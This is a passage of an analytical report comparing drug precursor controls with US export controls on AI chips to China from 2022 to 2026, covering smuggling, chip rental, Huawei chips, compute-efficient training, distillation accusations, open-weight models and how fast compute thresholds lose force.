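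Heavier penalties alone seem to do little. Under US sentencing guidelines, a dealer gets the same sentence for one gram of highly pure methamphetamine as for ten grams of a weaker mixture. Caulkins notes that this should have pushed the market toward a less pure drug, but most of it is still highly pure. However, the penalties mainly threaten sellers in the United States, while the producers who determine the purity are mostly in Mexico.

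A drop in one part of the precursor trade is weak evidence that producers are short of chemicals, as recent work on Mexico shows. NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, reports that observed precursor shipments fell as Mexico introduced new monitoring and port controls. But it warns that traffickers may have moved the trade by mislabelling chemicals, changing routes or bribing officials. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), published four months later, found that total shipments had been broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, companies and types of chemical had changed greatly. The two findings are compatible if the fall was temporary or affected only some shipments.

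Ten cases can't separate predictors that overlap this much. Researchers could learn more by studying the effects of existing controls in other countries. Giommoni and colleagues argue that if the sodium permanganate rule cut cocaine production in South America, it should have disrupted markets outside the United States too, because every country that consumes cocaine gets it from South America. A shortage only in North America would point to the fighting in Mexico instead, while a shortage on several continents would rule out that explanation but not the Colombian campaign against laboratories and shipments. To learn about stocks and knowledge, researchers could interview former producers about how they heard about a shortage, what they had in reserve and which alternatives they tried.

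## How AI developers responded to limits on chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have kept using American chips by buying them legally, smuggling them and renting computers abroad, and have learned to train good models with fewer chips. By December 2026 their best public model was about three months behind the best American ones. But the controls had large gaps for most of that time, so this outcome is a poor guide to what strict controls would achieve.

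### Why governments control chips

To train a language model, a developer has it predict text and adjusts billions of numbers to improve the predictions. This takes an enormous number of simple calculations, many of which can run at once, and specialised chips do them much faster than ordinary processors. Chips are easier to stop at a border than data and methods, which anyone can copy, because they are physical goods with very few sources. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. The supply of methamphetamine ingredients was similarly concentrated in 1995.

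Unlike precursors, chips can be reused. A chip that reached China in 2021 could still train models in 2026, though more slowly than a new one. Chip controls therefore slow the growth of a developer's compute (the processing power used to train or run a model) but don't remove what the developer already has.

### The export rules

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
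| November 2023 | The rules cover more chips, and Chinese-headquartered companies need licences wherever they operate | Tighter |
| January 2025 | A new rule requires licences for much of the world, but the government soon decides not to enforce it | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip it designed for that market | Tighter |
| July 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
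| January 2026 | Officials consider sales of more powerful chips to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences become necessary for five more countries and for many overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the first two rules, and Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the third.

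The January 2026 relaxation covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse sales of these chips to China. Shipments of a given chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. The relaxation applies only inside China, so a Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of refusal, even though the chip can do the same work in either place.

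AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the latest US rule, issued on 16 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies operating there. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt. Some Chinese AI developers, such as Alibaba, are also online retailers, so the rule's effect will depend on how officials separate the two uses. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

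### Buying, smuggling and renting American chips

At first, Chinese developers could legally get many of the chips they needed. High-Flyer, the investment fund that owns DeepSeek, had built a system of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the controls began in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just within the limits, including the H800, which DeepSeek used to train the models that made it famous. These chips resembled designer precursors, except that Nvidia sold them openly. The US government restricted them in October 2023.

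Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Confirmed cases are much smaller, and as with drugs, the number of known cases depends on how hard the authorities look. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

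Renting chips was easier to do openly. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). In 2025 the US government decided not to enforce the global licensing rule from January of that year, and it did not replace the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne, restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

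The government also moved slowly against companies it suspected of breaking the rules. Quartz (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department had to clarify that the 2023 licence requirement covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, but the Commerce Department had not. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expects the new general rule to affect China much more than blacklisting one company would. Closing particular suppliers had some of the largest effects on methamphetamine, but those companies supplied a big share of the market.

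### Chips made in China

Domestic chips are the clearest case of route substitution. Huawei makes the best-known ones, but production was small in 2025. In June of that year Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. He had a reason to present the controls as working, but other evidence also suggested that switching was difficult.

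Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system combines 384 chips, whereas a comparable Nvidia system has 72. Dylan Patel's team of chip analysts estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's system could do almost twice as many calculations per second but used about four times as much electricity, or roughly twice as much per calculation. Software was another obstacle. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while using Huawei chips to run the model.

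Mexican methamphetamine producers had similar difficulties after they returned to P2P but eventually closed the gap, and Chinese chipmakers may do the same. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) say American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. The newspaper is state-run, but this limited argument is sound, since a company that can't rely on Nvidia has more reason to pay for the difficult switch to another supplier.

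Some evidence suggests that leading Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia in 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such servers in Thailand, probably for training. am730 (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called his statement completely unfounded.

### Methods that need less compute

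DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, published in December 2024, gives the best-documented example of training with less compute. The final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of broadly similar ability released five months earlier, so DeepSeek used about 9% as much. The two companies' chips calculated at similar speeds, though the H800 exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek valued the run's chip time at $5.6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people mistook it for the full cost of developing the model.

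The combined effect of Moonshot's more recent improvements is harder to calculate. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, one technique in the company's Kimi K3 model matched a standard design with 20% less training compute, which on its own is equivalent to having 25% more chips. Moonshot combined it with several other changes. *Kimi K3*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, describes the company as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources".

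The chip shortage probably encouraged this work, but American companies also gain from using less compute. When DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a method, its American competitors can use it on many more chips. Better methods therefore help Chinese developers reach a given level of capability but don't necessarily help them catch up with the leaders.

A related response is to use more compute when a model runs. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, which can improve the answer without a larger model. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models on an index of test scores, puts R1 130 days behind. This approach reduces the need for training chips, but every long answer takes more compute, so a developer with many users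 will still run short of chips. American laboratories use it too. On another index, with both models at their highest reasoning settings, Kimi K3 scored 57 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. American companies object when a competitor distils their models in breach of their terms.

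In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek's share was about 1%, although it may have relied more on other companies' models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. None of the three companies had responded to Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

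The argument became more political after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a new model in 15 days. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusation reckless and noted that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

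Xian's reply is good evidence that K3 was not simply a copy of Fable, but weaker evidence that Fable contributed nothing. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was already public on 9 June, which would give Moonshot about five weeks to use it. Developers can also add distilled data late in training, after most of the computing is done. The experts' copyright argument is about whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened.

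On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation so far. Their joint advisory on distillation names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says they extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory also points out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of distilled data.

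OpenAI followed on 30 September with an account of a campaign it had stopped in July. It had noticed low-level activity on 1 July, and by 28 July it had identified 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a central part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it published no evidence for this. Most of the activity came too late to contribute to K3 but could have contributed to the next model, K3.1 Pro, released in October.

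China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the July claims in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, saying that they lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. If distillation is as common as the ministry says, at least one Chinese company has probably distilled an American model.

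DeepSeek had given a more specific answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, which could likewise have come from web pages containing Claude's answers. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes it as a sign of training on Anthropic's data.

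Some large-scale distillation very probably took place, since two competing companies and the US government all reported it. How much it helped is unclear. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would have been less than 1% of the total. A small amount of well-chosen data can substantially improve a model's reasoning or coding, but it can't replace the rest of the training. Just Security's view that engineering alone does not explain China's efficiency is therefore reasonable. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development, however, goes further than the published evidence.

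Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. The company sells competing models and has long supported the controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But developers do need compute to train on the outputs they collect, so distillation reduces the need for chips, perhaps substantially, without removing it.

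### Building on public weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone can adapt the model without paying for the original training. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* identifies Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, as the first open-weight model to come near the leading closed ones. The January 2025 export rule covered only the weights of closed models, so Llama remained available to everyone. That month DeepSeek released small versions of R1 built partly on Llama.

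This response now matters less to the leading Chinese developers, because their own open-weight models are the best available. American companies now depend on them. China's Ministry of Commerce says nearly 200 American start-ups asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. For a less advanced developer in any country, downloading a Chinese model may now be the cheapest way around a shortage of chips, at least for training.

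### How far behind China is

For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first public closed model that had matched or beaten its score. The table shows how many days after that closed model's release the open-weight model's weights came out.

| Model | Country | Weights released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
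| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days because the score it matched was a month older. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) says Moonshot had offered the model online from 23 October. Counted from that date, the initial lag was only 52 days. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) describes a Mozilla report that gives a slightly longer gap.

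All these figures leave out unreleased models, and both American and Chinese laboratories may have better ones. Ergo's position also shows that the lag doesn't measure access to chips alone, because Amazon faces no export controls and was almost six months behind. The comparison may be unfair, though, since the American laboratories with the strongest models keep their weights private.

### Did the controls fail?

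The small gap is the best evidence that the controls failed, and it seems to have narrowed while they were in force. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) says in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3 reduced the gap from more than a year to about four months. He adds that Moonshot improved on K3 even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation, which he takes as proof that Chinese developers don't depend on distillation. That is some evidence for his view, but Moonshot could have used data it collected before the defences were strengthened. Willison reports that Moonshot charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, which a company severely short of chips would be unlikely to do.

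A test score, however, reflects the quality of a developer's best model, while chips also limit how many experiments it can run, how often it can train a large model and how many users it can serve. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the restrictions on advanced chips, and he had little reason to make American policy look effective. She Zongming also notes that between late July and K3.1 Pro's release in October, Chinese developers released only small, fast models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of major ones. A shortage of compute could explain that, but three months is a short time and the companies may have been between major releases.

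The effect on scale and deployment is therefore plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. The evidence is much better that the controls, as the government enforced them, did not keep China's best developers far behind the frontier. Enforcement was too weak for us to conclude the same about chip controls in general. Chinese companies could legally buy slightly weaker chips for much of the period, and could rent the best ones abroad until its end.

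The November 2026 rule should be a better test. Overseas data centres have until about mid-February 2027 to get their licences. If rented chips were important, new Chinese flagship models should start to fall further behind some months after that, unless Huawei can supply enough chips to replace the rented ones.

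## Does AI capability have as many alternative routes?

A drug producer who changes route wants to end up with the same drug. An AI developer who loses access to chips may want a fixed capability, such as finding security flaws as well as the best model of 2025 could. Or it may want a place at the frontier, which means keeping up with competitors who are also improving. A fixed capability gets easier to reach every year, and once a developer publishes a model that has it, others can download it. Nothing seems to replace large amounts of compute at the frontier, because the leaders apply better methods to more chips.

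### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Developers need compute to train a model and then to run it, and the two needs fall at different rates. For training, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then described each model by

C = k · ln F + b

C is the model's capability, F is the number of operations its training took, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, so that only compute differed, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The F needed for a given C therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

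The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The three generations of Llama models give yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the highest figure but have no strong reason to exclude it.

Newer evidence suggests that better methods are still saving a lot of compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that since early 2026, OpenAI's models have improved about seven times faster than in 2022–2025 at predicting a fixed sample of the company's code. More compute could explain part of that acceleration, but the sixfold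 rate comes from older models and may now be too low.

The cost of running a model has fallen faster still, at least on benchmarks. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a score is first reached, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new level of performance. If so, part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin, which doesn't help a developer short of chips.

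Some other measures show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that a price index for the whole market, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models produce so much more text. Earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. The 13-fold figure is best read as the rate for someone who always picks the cheapest model that can pass a particular test.

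### How long a compute limit delays a fixed capability

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and a rule holds a developer to 10²⁵. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will be 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, which is still too much. It drops below the limit after about 1.3 years. In general,

delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g

where R is how many times too small the developer's compute is, and g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The table gives the delay in years.

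| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold shortfall | Hundredfold shortfall | Thousandfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The calculation assumes that the limit never changes, that the rate of progress holds for years, and that the developer learns new methods as soon as anyone else does. If the developer learns them a year late, the delay is a year longer. If its compute grows by half each year, a sixfold yearly gain becomes ninefold, and the tenfold shortfall lasts just over a year. A limit on chips is looser than a limit on operations, since a developer with a third of the chips can run them for three times as long.

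Thresholds in AI laws become less effective in the same way. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers start at 10²⁵ training operations instead of 10²⁶, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the lower threshold would keep models with that capability within the rules for only about 1.3 years longer.

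Proposed international agreements face the same difficulty if they rely on monitoring large computer clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such plans because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" of Anthropic's models, so the strongest may well have used more computation. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a model of its strength would still need about a third of that, or 10²⁶, with the methods of 2026. His numbers are guesses, but he is right that the disclosure doesn't establish how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require.

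A developer that starts from someone else's model doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. In cybersecurity, where a fixed capability could do serious harm, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind. Both lags are shorter than the 1.3 years in the example because a developer with plenty of chips had already done the training.

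### Do better methods help small developers as much as large ones?

The delay table also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that some of the most important methods don't. Earlier work had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Even after they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100-fold.

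Most of the missing gain probably came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount of compute for notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data adds another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, and both help small developers much less.

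At that typical 2023 budget, the reconstructed gains are about 2.1-fold a year, close to the top row of the table. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, they are perhaps 20-fold over a decade, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold shortfall would last almost eight years. No government is proposing a limit anywhere near that low (10¹⁶ is a billionth of 10²⁵), but the tighter a limit is, the more the delay is likely to exceed the table's figures.

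The 352-fold advantage is a very long extrapolation, because the team's largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. A developer restricted today also already has the transformer, so what matters is whether the next improvements depend on scale. The study can't show this because it stops at 2023. Some later designs may not depend on scale. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, keep a roughly constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers in the team's calculations.

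Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect is real but expects it to be small in practice. He argues that AI companies probably compare their methods every few months or every year, and that compute doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. In his hypothetical example, new methods look 3.3 times as efficient when tested at the new, larger scale and 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. This is a persuasive answer to his question, which is whether AI could improve itself quickly without more chips. It is less reassuring for a developer under a strict control, because a hundredfold cut in compute would move the developer much further down in scale than one year's growth had moved the leaders up.

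Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress as well, perhaps substantially, because a small developer could test and discard a method whose benefit appears only in large training runs. A small developer can avoid this problem by copying methods that a large developer has shown to work, if the large developer publishes them.

### Can anything replace compute at the frontier?

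Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how far a chip shortage sets back a developer that has the same methods as its competitors. A developer with a tenth of its competitors' training compute is 0.39 units lower on their scale (0.168 × ln 10). The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the developer is about eight months behind. If its compute also stays fixed while the leaders' grows, better methods still give it about 0.3 units a year, but it falls a further five or six months behind each year.

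By the same arithmetic, the three-month lag of the best Chinese model corresponds to a bit less than half the training compute of the American model it matched. That may be about right for single training runs, or the Chinese developers may have had less compute than that and made up the difference with better methods and distillation.

A developer could also try to replace compute with people. Much of its compute goes into experiments, and more researchers might choose experiments better and so need fewer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. The simpler of their two models is

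ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

If wages (w) rise by 1% relative to the price of compute (r), a company uses σ% more research compute per employee (K/H). This model gives a σ of 2.58, so companies can easily substitute compute for labour, or labour for compute.

Their other model counts experiments near the size of a frontier model instead of raw compute, and estimates σ at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that no number of researchers can make up for missing experiments. The two models give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

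Neither result is reliable. The near-zero estimate depends on changes in the number of near-frontier experiments, but Whitfill and Wu held that number constant. They had no data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single press report about OpenAI. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

How much extra labour could make up for lost compute depends heavily on which model is closer to the truth. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1. A developer that lost nine tenths of its research compute would then need about 6.6 times as much labour to keep up its pace. With the same starting weights and a σ of 2.58, it would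 need only about 2.2 times as much, while with a σ of 0, no amount would be enough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and proposes ways to resolve the question. The best way would be for a laboratory to give its teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

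Research labour increasingly runs on chips. According to Tadepalli, the evaluation group METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. He thinks the true share is below half, because Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments. Either way, a developer that tries to replace experiments with AI researchers needs chips to run those researchers.

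The leading companies' spending suggests that they haven't found a substitute for chips either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so the totals don't measure research needs alone. Still, a company that trains so efficiently probably wouldn't increase its spending this fast if better methods could replace chips.

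### AI compared with chemical routes

When their compute is limited, AI developers mostly find ways to need less of it, which isn't route substitution. A methamphetamine producer who got more of the drug from each kilogram of ephedrine would still be using the same route. Developers do switch routes when they start from another developer's model, by downloading its weights or distilling its outputs.

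| | Illegal drugs | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct routes | One or two main ones for most drugs, often with many possible precursors | Two for a fixed capability (train a model or start from someone else's); in effect one at the frontier |
| Cost gap to the next best | Small for a close chemical relative; a weaker drug for years after Mexico's ban | Very small if a suitable model is public; very large for training without advanced chips |
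| Shared input | Routes need different chemicals, though cocaine always needs coca | Everything needs compute, in widely varying amounts |
| Public knowledge | Main routes known for decades; practical skill is scarcer | Many methods published; the newest often secret |
| Copying | Instructions copy freely, but every batch needs more chemicals | A trained model copies almost freely, but running it needs chips |

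The case that AI has more routes is strongest for a fixed level of capability. Developers can combine better designs, better data and longer reasoning, and nobody knows how far the compute requirement can fall, whereas chemistry sets a minimum amount of precursor per kilogram of a drug. But the savings from these methods overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, a set of improvements that should have multiplied to a 21.7-fold gain produced only a 7.9-fold gain when combined. A long list of methods therefore overstates how much compute a developer can do without.

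The case for fewer routes is that they share an input, advanced chips. A regulator who lists ephedrine has to list P2P separately, then P2P's own precursors, then their relatives. A rule that covers every chip above a certain performance is more like listing a whole chemical family, and it affects training, distillation and AI research labour at once. The main gap is chips made outside the rule's reach, and it is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

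Secrecy also reduces the number of routes open to a follower. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A restricted developer may therefore have to rediscover the newest methods, which drug producers rarely had to do, and with fewer chips for experiments.

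The analogy fails most clearly because AI models can be copied. If a precursor control stops nine tenths of a chemical's supply, drug output should fall sharply until producers find more. But a compute control can stop nine out of ten developers and everyone will still have the capability if the tenth publishes its weights. To keep a fixed capability scarce, a control has to stop every developer that would publish or leak it, which is a much harder standard than any precursor control has had to meet.

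Mexico's ephedrine ban hurt producers for as long as P2P gave them a weaker drug, which could in principle have been permanent. A fixed limit on training compute, however, weakens every year even if nobody evades it, so a government has to keep lowering the limit or accept that it only delays advances in AI capability.

Running a model is the part of AI that most resembles drug production, because every use requires more compute, just as every batch requires more precursor. Chip controls can therefore limit how many copies a developer runs long after they stop limiting what a single copy can do. This would constrain someone who wanted to run a hundred thousand AI agents at once, but would hardly affect someone who needed one good answer.
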